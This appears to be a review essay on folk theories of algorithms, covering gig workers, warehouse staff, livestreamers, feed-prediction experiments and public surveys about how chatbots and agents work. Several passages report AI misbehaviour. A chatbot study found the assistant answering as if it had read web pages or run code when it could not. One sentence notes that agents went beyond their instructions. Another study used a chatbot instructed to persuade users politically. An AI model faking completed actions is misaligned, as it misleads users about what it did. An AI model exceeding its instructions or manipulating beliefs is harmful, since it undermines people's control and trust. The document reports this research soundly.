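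Several drivers suspected that Uber was taking more than the 25% it claimed. One said a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. The records show that Uber did take more than half of some fares, while other fares did not even cover the driver's pay. The mean share stayed at 25%, as Uber says, but Uber takes a larger share of expensive trips. If it kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages would be 25%, but Uber would have kept £17 of the £50, or 34%. So the drivers were largely right about the money, although a driver who asked only the passengers on suspicious trips would have overestimated Uber's usual share.

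Drivers also thought a wave of recruitment had made them wait longer. Waiting time did rise, and in most months since 2023 the drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. This fits their explanation, but the researchers did not measure recruitment, and passenger demand or traffic may also have changed.

The evidence that newcomers do better is mixed. The paper states that drivers who joined after the change earned higher rates and pulled up the average, and that pay fell further for the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. That fall is about 8%, smaller than the 14% in the table's first row, so the numbers as they stand don't support the claim of a larger fall. Perhaps only the table's figures allow for inflation. Among the 114 drivers, years of experience made no clear difference to who gained and who lost.

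Of this group, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, though both sets of drivers had earned similar amounts before. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more of the trips they were offered, as the theory that refusals are punished would predict. But the difference was small, and people who get better offers will naturally accept more of them. Personal pricing could also explain the split, but the split isn't enough to show that it happened.

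Finally, drivers complained that they could no longer predict their pay. To estimate how well drivers could at best predict it from experience, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested it on a later year's. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well (0.84), but one trained on 2022 trips failed for 2023 (−54). This seems to confirm that the new pricing made drivers' old knowledge useless. But a model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well (0.79), so the model or the records may explain part of the collapse. Training on 2023 trips gave a score of 0.89 for 2024, which suggests that drivers could learn the new system in time.

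Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the study's figures. The drivers in the study are a small group out of about 100,000 in the UK, and those with complaints may have been more likely to hand over their data. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes. These objections apply more to the averages for pay and waiting than to the finding that Uber's share now varies from trip to trip, which follows directly from the records.

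### Testing a theory on the warehouse floor

Warehouse workers can check some of their ideas much faster than drivers can. An Amazon worker who tries something new can watch the rate on the screen go up or down, and can ask a manager what the computer records. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees assumed that the computer tracked everything. When she moved to a job carrying empty containers, she noticed that managers no longer scanned her badge. She asked why and learned that they typed those hours in by hand.

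Workers use this knowledge in what they call "tricks". A worker with ten copies of the same book can scan one copy and the shelf ten times, then shelve all ten together, so that the software records very fast work. Pickers with a bad route through the warehouse log out for five minutes so that the system gives it to someone else. Friends at neighbouring stations can scan an item for each other during toilet breaks, so that neither builds up time off task.

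The tricks are fairly good evidence that these workers understand part of the system, since they would soon see from their rate if a trick was based on a wrong idea. But Cheon and Erickson had no access to Amazon's software and relied on workers' accounts. They point out that most of the tricks serve the company's interests, because workers use them to reach the target rather than to challenge it.

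### Agencies that supply the theory

Some workers get their theories from a firm that profits from them. In China, agencies called multi-channel networks recruit and train livestreamers, whose income comes mainly from viewers' gifts. For *Constructing Algorithmic Authority*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) spent nine months in three agencies in Beijing and Changsha and interviewed 24 streamers, seven former streamers and 13 agency staff.

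Among themselves, the staff treated the platforms' algorithms as unpredictable. They tested formats and schedules and collected rules of thumb, such as that streams shorter than 40 minutes never get recommended, but admitted that nobody could say whether the advice would work for a particular person. One manager called the process "highly random". His agency recruited many attractive newcomers, spent little on each, and put its resources into the few the algorithm picked.

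Streamers heard a much more confident story from their agencies, which told them that the algorithm was fair and rewarded effort, good looks and good equipment. Seven streamers remembered hearing at the start that it "doesn't care who you are". This message appealed to young women from rural areas who had few other ways to earn a living. It is almost the opposite of the belief among some TikTok users that the feed suppresses certain groups.

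The theory also helped agencies sell equipment. They encouraged some performers to buy a microphone for 4,000 yuan that was worth about 2,500 on the open market, although the price included a mixer and technical support. A streamer identified as L19 spent 10,000 yuan on a camera after his agency said it would improve his ranking. When nothing changed, the agency suggested better make-up or a new background. A theory like this is very hard to disprove, because there is always something else the streamer could have done.

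Many streamers blamed themselves. One described smiling through exhaustion in case the algorithm noticed him that day. An agency manager said that if streamers believe in the algorithm, "they'll work hard for free". Others came to doubt the algorithm but carried on, partly because they had already put so much into streaming. One woman left her agency and streamed alone for another six months, still expecting her effort to be rewarded, before she gave up.

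Streamers could leave their agencies fairly easily, so belief probably kept some of them working, but several also had no idea what other job they could get. The researchers recruited many interviewees through the agencies, and one of the team had written reports for agencies. This gave them unusual access but may also have affected who spoke to them and how freely.

### Whom workers hold responsible

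The Indian workers mostly thought that people were in charge. When Kumar and Narayanan asked who decided on orders, pay and incentives, the workers mentioned supervisors, store managers and "a team in Bangalore". Most were unfamiliar with AI, and some who had heard of it did not think their company used it. Kumar and Narayanan treat the belief that people make the decisions as a misunderstanding, because algorithms make the individual allocations. But people choose the rules, penalties and targets, and the review article *Algorithmic Management* notes that supervisors and team leaders still have important roles in delivery platforms and warehouses. A worker who thinks the app assigned an order because a team in Bangalore set it up that way may therefore be quite accurate.

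Amazon workers can often name the manager responsible for a decision about them. Managers can excuse recorded time off task, issue a warning for it, or edit the records, so some workers take care to stay on good terms with them. One interviewee complained that certain managers used the tracking to harass people, adding, "I don't think that's necessarily a technology thing". Others blamed faulty equipment, or the company for applying one standard to very different tasks.

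Chinese couriers blame the platform's system when customers misjudge them, but they still have to deal with those customers. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers. Customers often took a motionless dot on the map as a sign of laziness, although the restaurant might be late with the food or the courier's phone might have lost its signal. One courier called this a system problem but said, "in the end I am the one who bears it". Complaints can lead to fines, so couriers adapt their work to how it looks on the map. Some move about a little while they wait, and some avoid faster shortcuts where they would lose their signal and vanish from the customer's screen.

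Online freelancers have a similar problem with ratings. *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout* (2026) describes clients who blame workers for delays caused by power cuts. The platform keeps the client's score but not the circumstances, so later clients see only the score.

These are mostly accounts from small groups of volunteers, and they are weak evidence about blame. Workers criticised an app, a firm or a manager in passing, but that doesn't measure how they would divide the fault or show whether those who blame the firm are more likely to complain than those who blame the app. The cases do suggest that other things matter as much as whom workers blame, above all whether there is anyone to complain to. Indian workers used their apps' chat support more than any other feature, and found it useful for cancelling an order but poor for disputes over pay, penalties or blocked accounts. Many wanted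 to phone a person who had to answer by a deadline.

Organising seems to depend on workers being able to compare their situations. The Delhi couriers knew what others earned, and some whose own pay had not changed joined the strike. The strikers switched off their accounts until the company raised payouts, without proving how the software set their pay. Live-streamers who doubted their agency usually did so alone, and they often took someone else's success as proof that the system worked.

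Drivers who share data can turn their suspicions into claims that others can check, as the Uber records show. In *Gig2Gether*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a tool for sharing earnings and experiences across three US platforms and tried it with 16 workers for a week. Participants liked the idea of investigating their guesses about the algorithms together, but a week was too short to see whether they would. The EU's Platform Work Directive is meant to reduce the need for guesswork by requiring platforms to tell workers about their automated systems.

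Most workers in these studies adapted on their own. In the University of Göttingen interview *When the algorithm becomes the boss*, researcher Martin Adam says that drivers keep reassessing what they can do, and that a lot depends on their resources. Some try to work out the algorithm, while others sign up with several platforms so that they can afford to leave one. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 managers at food and grocery delivery platforms about how they notice, interpret and respond to workers' resistance. They raise the possibility that workers who outwit the software help the company improve it. If so, workers' correct theory of an algorithm may become wrong because they acted on it.

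## How accurate are folk theories, and can explanation improve them?

A folk theory can accurately predict what a system will do without accurately describing how it works. Bill's valve theory was right about fuel use but wrong about the furnace. Conversely, an engineer can understand every step of a ranking program and still not know which of two posts it will put first, because the answer depends on more numbers than anyone can hold in their head.

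Popowski and colleagues could measure both kinds of accuracy in their American participants, because they had built the 25 feeds themselves.

### Predicting 25 invented feeds

Each participant saw one feed of political posts from Twitter, with about 50 people per feed. Each post showed its text, date, and numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets. Participants knew that an algorithm had sorted the posts, but not which one. They began with twelve posts, six that the algorithm had ranked very high and six very low, and could ask for more. They then did ten practice rounds, guessing which of two new posts would rank higher and learning whether they were right. Finally, they answered 30 test questions without feedback. They earned ten cents for each correct answer beyond the half they could expect to get by guessing.

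The researchers predicted that people would succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions. It had to be available, meaning that the idea behind it comes to mind easily. Ranking by likes is available, but ranking by the share of commas in the punctuation is not, because hardly anyone thinks of commas. It had to be compact, meaning that people can grasp it as a single idea. One feed was not compact because it favoured good or bad writing depending on whether a post had more likes than the median. It also had to be aligned, which here means only that the software applies the idea as a person would. Ranking by likes was no longer aligned once the researchers added random errors to the counts.

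People averaged 85% on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other twenty, which is barely better than guessing. They scored 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the twenty. Meeting only one or two conditions made no significant difference.

The complexity of the software mattered much less. One of the five predictable feeds used a large language model to rate how well each post was written. Yet people did little better than chance on the feed that ranked posts by counting first-person pronouns, which is trivial for a computer.

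Part of this result is true by definition, since an aligned algorithm is one that agrees with human judgment. But the researchers registered their hypothesis in advance, and the gap is large. The claim that these three conditions are exactly what people need is less certain, because the researchers used their own judgment to decide whether each algorithm met each condition, and only five algorithms met all three.

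### Right answers from wrong theories

Participants also described in their own words what they thought their algorithm did, and only 133 of the 1,250 (11%) closely or completely matched the real rule. Of these, 125 had one of the five predictable feeds, so about half the people in that group worked out the rule. (The researchers report 61%, which does not fit their own counts.) Finding the rule was evidently harder than applying it, since people with a completely correct theory scored 97.5%, while people with a completely wrong one averaged 55%.

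Still, about 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the rule. For example, many people thought the feed sorted only by likes also counted retweets, replies and views. They predicted it very well because, in the posts the researchers compared, ranking by replies, retweets or views always gave the same order as ranking by likes. If post A has 9,000 likes and 700 replies, and post B has 20 likes and 2 replies, someone who counts only likes will pick A, and so will someone who adds likes and replies together (9,700 against 22).

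This worked because each question paired a post from near the top of the ranking with one from near the bottom. With closer pairs, the theories would give different predictions. If post C has 600 likes and 20 replies and post D has 500 likes and 400 replies, the combined theory puts D first (900 against 620), but the real feed puts C first. A user who acted on the combined theory might spend hours starting arguments under their own posts to get replies, with no effect on their rank.

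Other successes look like luck. One woman scored 87% by always choosing the shorter post, although her feed used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Her rule depended on a pattern in that set of posts and would probably fail on others.

Among participants whose feeds did not depend on engagement, 44% thought that it mattered, and 19% wrongly credited the time of posting. More than 50 people described adding factors to their theory after a practice question proved it wrong. Some ended up with a list of factors, such as views, retweets, date and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden, but did not know how they combined. Such a list is hard to disprove because some combination of the factors could explain almost any order of posts. This may be one reason folk theories of real feeds persist despite so much contrary experience.

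### Why real feeds are harder to predict

The feed on X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced how the software assembles the main timeline. It gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, removes those that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and ranks the rest. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), each post's score combines predictions of replies, reposts, likes, profile clicks, video views and negative feedback.

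People already know about engagement, so Popowski and colleagues think that feeds like this fail mainly on the other two conditions. A weighted mixture of many predictions isn't one idea, and people can't apply the mixture as the software does without knowing the weights. They also see the wrong numbers, since the count under a post shows how many people have liked it so far, while the software uses an estimate of whether this user will like it.

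The mixture also changes. By one analyst's reading of the files X published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, so anyone who had correctly learned the old formula was now wrong. Other platforms also combine several aims. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes a 2022 guide to recommender systems: "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

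Publishing code has not made X's system fully open to inspection. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the public code depends on a model, list or setting that the company has not released. The parts that decide how posts are ranked and which ones disappear are among the hardest to inspect. By default, the code reduces the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow to 75% of their original value, but X can override that number in the live system.

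Popowski's experiment doesn't show how well people predict their own feeds, because it took about 20 minutes, the algorithms never changed, and everyone with the same algorithm had the same ranking. A feed that personalised well might be easier to predict, because "it picks what I like" is a single, familiar idea and users know their own tastes. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it.

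How accurate a person's theory needs to be also depends on what they are doing. Someone who browses for fun can manage with the theory that popular posts are shown more and offensive ones less, but a person who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery needs to know exactly which posts the software will suppress.

People make mistakes even about chatbots they have set up themselves. For *Neural Transparency* (2025), researchers asked people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, and to predict its character. Participants overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. The researchers compared these predictions with activity inside the model that they associate with each trait, so they did not directly test what the chatbot would have said. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some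 users believed that a chatbot forgets everything when a conversation ends, and opened a new chat to clear its memory. That works only if the product keeps nothing between chats.

### When an explanation unsettles people

Some experiments from 2018 found that explaining a system, the obvious way to correct a wrong theory about it, can backfire, at least in the eyes of the user. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) asked people to write about an emotional experience while a dial called the E-meter showed how positive or negative a program rated the text. The program had scores for 600 words and added up the scores of those that appeared in the text. One version showed only the dial, while the other also coloured each word according to its score, which revealed nearly everything about how the program worked.

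The researchers first interviewed students as they used the program. Some who had seen only the dial were baffled, and one suspected that its movements were fake. The colours cleared this up, but they confused another student, whose complaint became the paper's title. He or she had assumed that the program compared the numbers of positive and negative words. The student was nearly right, and had missed only that some words count more than others, so one "angry" can cancel out several mildly positive words.

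A second study, with 41 people online, measured both reactions. The researchers compared each person's own rating of their text with the dial's. People who saw the colours thought the program less accurate than people who saw only the dial when the two ratings agreed, but more accurate when the ratings were far apart. In the fitted model, someone who fully agreed with the dial would rate its accuracy at about 7.0 without the colours and 5.6 with them. Someone three points away from the dial would rate it at about 1.8 without the colours and 3.5 with them.

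So the explanation reassured people who were puzzled but unsettled people who were content. The second group's lower opinion of the program was often better informed, because the program ignored context and its estimates were off by an average of 16 points out of 100. One participant noticed that it had counted "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled".

In *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), Springer and Whittaker had 74 people use two versions of a program that rates text, one with a plain dial and one with colouring. Beforehand, participants expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards they split 37 to 37 on which they would use again. About a quarter of those who chose the plain dial said it took the whole context into account. Both versions ran the same program, so hiding how it worked had led these people to think better of it but understand it less accurately.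 Springer and Whittaker suggested explaining in stages, whenever the user asks for more. The program would first give a sentence on how it calculates the rating, then show the most influential words, then the rest.

The E-meter was simple enough to explain truthfully and almost completely. Nobody can explain a modern chatbot that fully, and a chatbot's own account of why it gave an answer may not match the process that produced the answer. Such accounts can still help people predict what a chatbot will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a chatbot's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up, first without the chatbot's explanation and then with it. The second predictions were better, though some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. AI systems given the same task also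 improved, the weaker one about twice as much as the stronger.

An explanation can therefore help people predict a system's behavior even if it misdescribes how the system works. Conversely, Popowski and colleagues cite research in which showing people how a model really worked could make them worse at predicting its behavior, because the true account was too complicated to use.

### Machines, tools or companions

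Most people never see an explanation of a particular system, but they do hear general messages about what AI is. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested how such messages affect beliefs about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video of under five minutes, which presented the models as machines (how they produce text), tools (which tasks they suit) or companions (social partners with intentions of their own). The fourth group watched nothing. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how much they thought the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

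The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning rose from 4.47 to 5.00, and ratings of emotional capacities, which included free will, rose from 1.62 to 2.15. Ratings of bodily capacities did not change. The effect remained after the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what they had heard.

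The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on these ratings, but people who had watched any video were more confident in their ratings than those who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47). A video about how the models work may therefore make people more certain of the opinion they already had. Viewers of the tool video also trusted the models' output more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31), so a less human description does not always make people more cautious.

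A replication in August 2025 with 604 new people again found that the companion video raised the ratings. Participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of both the right and the wrong answers came with an explanation that contradicted itself. People agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. They agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the contradictory ones, though those who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the contradictory ones. People accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The machine video may have made people more alert to contradictions, but it couldn't supply facts they didn't know. The study measured all these effects within minutes of the video, so they may not last.

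### Teaching people or changing the system

Teaching can change what people do without giving them an accurate theory of how AI works. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a brief warning that chatbots can have such instructions and may present facts selectively. Their beliefs changed about half as much, and their trust in generative AI in general was not significantly lower. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a chatbot in a science task, at least in the short term.

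Teaching people how AI works has less certain benefits. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but the two groups rated their ability to recognise AI persuasion about the same. These self-ratings are not directly comparable with Orchinik and Rand's results, which measured how far beliefs moved. Still, the two studies suggest that people who need to resist persuasion should learn about persuasion.

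The alternative is to build systems that people can predict without being taught how they work. One of the five predictable feeds ranked posts by how factual they sounded, and participants could learn its behaviour in minutes even though a language model did the ranking. For existing feeds, Popowski and colleagues suggest showing users a score for each post or explaining the weights more precisely. They concede that companies may refuse, because users could then game the system. A predictable feed can still be bad, and another of the five put the most toxic posts first.

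None of these studies compared the two approaches directly. Changing the system looks like the better way to help people predict which posts a feed will favour, because a course can't teach a formula that the company keeps partly secret and may soon change. Teaching is better suited to facts that hold across products, such as that feeds leave things out and that a chatbot may have instructions its user can't see. The two can also work together, since Popowski and colleagues cite evidence that explanations of an algorithm's signals help more when people have had some general teaching about algorithms.

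People can predict what an algorithm will do without knowing who controls it. Someone could correctly answer every question about a feed sorted by likes and still believe that nobody had decided to sort it that way. One of the false statements in the Dutch survey by Zarouali and colleagues was about who controls algorithms.

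## Do people think AI runs itself and teaches itself?

In the summer of 2019, 54% of 2,106 Dutch adults marked as true the statement that algorithms are completely independent, without human influence. In American polls from 2025 and 2026, many respondents instead pictured a chatbot as a machine that people have filled with rules or answers. The difference comes partly from the questions, since "AI runs itself" can mean several things.

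A listener who uses a music app might think that nobody at the company shapes what it does, that it keeps teaching itself as people use it, or that it finds its own ways of reaching goals that other people set. Or she might think that she controls it herself, because it plays what she has trained it to play. She can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, the app may well change every day, but that doesn't mean nobody controls the changes.

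### Independent and neutral

The Dutch figure comes from the survey by Zarouali and colleagues. Its respondents first read a short introduction that gave content recommendation as an example of what algorithms do. The table shows the percentage of each group who marked each of the five statements true.

| | Independent of humans | Always neutral | Can solve every problem in society | Reason as well as humans | Will replace media workers |
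|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 54 | 53 | 44 | 54 | 64 |
| Aged 18–34 | 45 | 42 | 40 | 46 | 60 |
| Aged 35–54 | 50 | 44 | 38 | 49 | 63 |
| Aged 55 and over | 59 | 62 | 49 | 60 | 66 |
| Low education | 63 | 68 | 59 | 65 | 71 |
| Moderate education | 51 | 52 | 43 | 53 | 64 |
| High education | 44 | 31 | 21 | 39 | 53 |

Older people, less educated people and women marked more statements as true. Belief in neutrality differed more by education (68% against 31%) than belief in independence did (63% against 44%). The most educated respondents weren't agreeing with everything, since only 21% of them thought that algorithms could solve every problem in society, so some of the 44% who believed in independence probably did think that algorithms run without people.

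The overall figure of 54% is harder to interpret, because guessing combined with a habit of agreeing with survey statements could produce a similar figure. Of the respondents who marked all five statements as true, 74% said they had no source of information about algorithms, compared with 20% of those who marked none. People also tended to give the same answer throughout, so their scores varied much more than if everyone had guessed each answer separately (a standard deviation of 1.75 instead of about 1.1). Some respondents may have had a consistent picture of powerful, impartial software, while others may just have ticked "true" five times.

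The sample was also rather old, with more than half of the respondents aged 55 or over, but this matters little. The figure for independence would still have been 51% if the three age groups had been equal in size.

Taken literally, the statement about independence is false for every feed, chatbot and agent that a company sells or runs. People choose the data and the target, and they keep adjusting the software after launch. But a sensible respondent who was thinking of single decisions could still have marked it true. Nobody at a video site picks the next clip for each viewer, and the researchers themselves note that some algorithms make decisions with no human involved. The survey can't distinguish this respondent from one who thinks the software has no makers. A clearer question would have asked who decides what a feed should aim for, with the company, its users, the software and "don't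 know" as possible answers.

The belief that algorithms are always neutral is also false. The researchers accept that an algorithm without data is an inert procedure with no bias, but say bias can come from the data, the people who build and run the system, and the company's commercial preferences. The word "always" makes this item easier to mark than the one about independence.

Two of the other items are now dated. In 2019, the researchers marked the statement about reasoning as false because algorithms could not make critical decisions, cope with unforeseen situations or be creative. This was a fair description of recommender systems, and mostly still is. But the word "algorithm" also covers the language models of 2026, and some AI systems now do better than people at tasks that plainly require reasoning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites an AI system that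 answers specialist questions about scientific papers by retrieving and reading them. Its precision was 85%, against 74% for PhD-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. Someone who marks the statement as true today could be right if they have the best chatbots in mind rather than their video feed.

The researchers argued against the forecast that algorithms will replace media workers because newsrooms were using algorithms to support journalists and the technology was also creating new jobs. They warned that the forecast might come true in a "far-distant future". The statement includes no number of workers or time frame, so two people who agree about the facts could answer differently. It was the only item on which the age groups did not differ significantly.

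### Rules, scripts and databases

The American surveys don't show whether the Dutch beliefs have become more or less common, because the Americans answered different questions about different technology. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults to say in their own words what they think of first when they hear "AI". *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 7% images and videos. Feeds and recommendations are not among the categories that at least 3% of people mentioned. Many people asked about "AI" in 2026 therefore think of chatbots such as ChatGPT, while the Dutch respondents had just read about algorithms that recommend content.

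In the same survey, 34% thought they interacted with AI less often than several times a week. Some of them probably scroll through a feed every day without counting it as interacting with AI.

The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025 about how chatbots work. They released the data, and a blog post, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), gives the results. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. But when asked what a chatbot is doing when it answers, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the intended answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a person in the background writes each answer.

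The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write. Only 39% of respondents chose the intended answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers wrote down the rules, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. So over half greatly overestimated how much of the detailed work people do, since nobody writes a chatbot's rules for making sentences by hand.

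The belief that programmers wrote an AI's rules is nearly the opposite of the belief that AI teaches itself. People who hold it are right that a company is responsible for the system, but they may wrongly expect the company to be able to find the rule behind a bad answer and delete it.

The belief that AI looks up its answers in a database is partly true in 2026. A language model on its own does not look up answers, but many products search the web or a set of documents and add the results to the model's input. Lin cites a test in which adding this kind of search made GPT-4 much more accurate on factual questions. Even then, the model composes the reply, which may misreport what the search found. The poll asked about AI in general and did not say whether the chatbot could search, so an experienced user might reasonably have hesitated.

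The intended answer is also incomplete. Lin agrees that these models predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but considers it a misconception to call them "just autocomplete", because further training changes how they behave and tools change what they can do.

Regular users did no better than other people on this question, with 27% choosing the prediction answer and 44% the database. Similarly, Eslami's team found that years of Facebook membership made no noticeable difference to whether people knew about the filter. A chatbot that looked up its answers could produce the same text as one that composed them, so using a chatbot doesn't by itself teach people which kind it is.

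### Does the system go on learning in use?

Neither the Searchlight question about learning to write nor the Dutch statement about independence covered whether a system keeps learning after its release, so they don't measure how many people believe in self-learning. The belief itself can still be checked against real products.

Recommendation feeds come closest to AI that teaches itself. Suppose a man watches three videos about sourdough, and the company then retrains its prediction model on his record and millions of others. The new model may predict that people who watch bread videos also like pottery videos. No employee wrote that connection down, and perhaps none knows about it. The man would be right to think that the feed learned something from him that nobody taught it.

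He would still be wrong to conclude that nobody decided what it learns. If a company records how long people watch but never asks whether they were glad they did, its software will be good at predicting viewing time but unable to predict regret. For feeds, the belief that AI teaches itself is half true, because the system keeps changing in use, but towards a target that people chose.

The belief is mostly false for chatbots, because their parameters normally stay fixed during use. Lin distinguishes the parameters from two other places where a chatbot can hold information. One is the context, the text the product gives the model as input each time. The other is storage outside the model, such as user profiles and logs, from which the product can copy passages into the context.

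Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is allergic to peanuts and asks for a recipe. The chatbot can leave out the peanuts because her remark is in the context. If the conversation gets very long, the remark may drop out of the context, and the chatbot may suggest a recipe with peanuts. If she comes back a week later, it can take the allergy into account only if the product saved a note or can search her old conversations. The model hasn't learned anything in any of these cases. Her conversation could affect the parameters of a later version, but only if people at the company decided to train on it.

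She would also be wrong to think the chatbot keeps nothing. Lin treats "it learns from my chats and remembers me" and "it remembers nothing" as two versions of one mistake, since both ignore where a particular product stores information and who can reuse it. He finds a similar mistake in publishers' rules for authors, so people with expertise evidently hold such folk theories too. The rules treat anything typed into any generative AI as available to the company that runs it, although products differ in what they log and keep.

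Chat logs show people acting on such beliefs. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from a free public chatbot that ran between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot had no accounts and could not remember earlier sessions, access the web, run programs or open files. The researchers used a language model to screen 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, then checked the 754 it flagged. In 450 of those, the user had asked for something the chatbot could not do. Some users, for instance, gave it a web address and told it to fetch data from there.

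That is about 4% of the conversations, but many more users may have held the same beliefs without testing them. Some of the 450 may not have held these beliefs and only wanted to see what would happen. The chatbot refused outright in only a minority of cases, and in others it answered as if it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, it refused least often when a result was easiest to fake. A user who believed that the chatbot could read a web page might therefore get a plausible summary and become more certain that it could.

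O'Brien and colleagues stress that whether such a belief is false depends on the product and the date. OpenAI first offered a tool for running Python code in 2023, to paying GPT-4 users who switched it on, and later made it standard. The belief that ChatGPT can run a program could therefore have been wrong one year and right the next. The same is true of memory between conversations, so it makes little sense to ask people whether "chatbots remember you" without naming a product and its settings.

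### Who chose that step?

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps. The software treats some of the model's output as actions, such as searching a website or running a program, then feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next action. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a test fails. The agent might open a file, change a line, run the test and, if it still fails, try something else. The programmer set the goal, and the developer supplied the tools and set limits on them, but nobody specified which file to open.

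The belief that AI chooses how to do a task is therefore true of agents, within limits that depend on their tools and permissions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported cases where their agents had gone beyond their instructions. The belief is true in a weaker sense of chatbots, which choose words that nobody dictated, and in a still weaker sense of feeds, which apply a scoring formula that the company set. An agent can choose how to do a task without teaching itself anything, because the model behind it can stay fixed throughout.

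Americans are divided on whether AI runs itself. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison report *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 42% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33% disagreed and 25% took neither side. Only 22% agreed that such systems can make the right decisions without human supervision.

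Both statements are poor measures of whether people think AI acts by itself. "What humans tell them" could refer to the user's request or to everything the developer built in. The statement is false for agents if it means that a person spelled out each step, but mostly true if it means that people start the task and provide the tools. The statement about right decisions combines two questions, because someone who thinks AI acts alone but decides badly should disagree, and so should someone who thinks it never acts alone.

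The researchers also described AI to respondents before asking the questions. They explained that AI lets machines "learn" and change, and that some machines can therefore work without human supervision. This probably nudged people towards thinking of AI as autonomous. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a video of under five minutes changed how many mental capacities people credited to chatbots, so a paragraph might have some effect too. If so, the share who think that AI only follows instructions may really be higher than 42%. But everyone got the same description, so there is no way to measure its effect.

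In the same survey, 65% agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, a statement that presupposes the systems make decisions. Since 42% agreed that AI can do only what humans tell it, some people must have agreed with both statements. They may see no conflict between the two, or they may have answered each without considering the other. These answers can't establish whether thinking of AI as autonomous changes whom people blame, but researchers have tested this in vignette experiments.

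Some people go further and think AI has intentions. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* found that 37% of Americans thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47% thought it did not, and 16% were not sure. Only 353 people answered this question, in September 2025, and the margin of error was ±6.8 percentage points, so opinion may have been more evenly split than it looks. The question also left "intentions" undefined. A respondent could say yes because an agent that works through a plan has something like an intention in a practical sense, without thinking that it wants anything. Lin suggests keeping words such as "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified roles of this kind.

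### A control that did nothing

Many people also think they have some control over the systems they use. This is partly true of feeds, because clicks and settings affect what people see, though the company decides which ones count and by how much. But people can't easily check whether a setting works. Someone who taps "show fewer posts like this" has no second feed to compare with their own, so they may feel just as much in control if the setting does nothing.

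In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues built a feed and gave some people a working control for it and others a control that ordered the posts at random. They interviewed people using the feed in one study and compared groups online in the other. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked, which the researchers called a placebo effect. The researchers also asked about real social media and found that using the existing settings made little difference to people's satisfaction. People often relied on their own tricks instead, such as scrolling quickly past posts they did not want.

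The effect was much smaller when Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested it again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). They had 762 American adults, from a panel recruited by random selection, browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical-looking slider that divided the posts at random. Other groups had no control, and one had a button that only swapped the first two threads. In the original experiment, the fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. This time the largest gap between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

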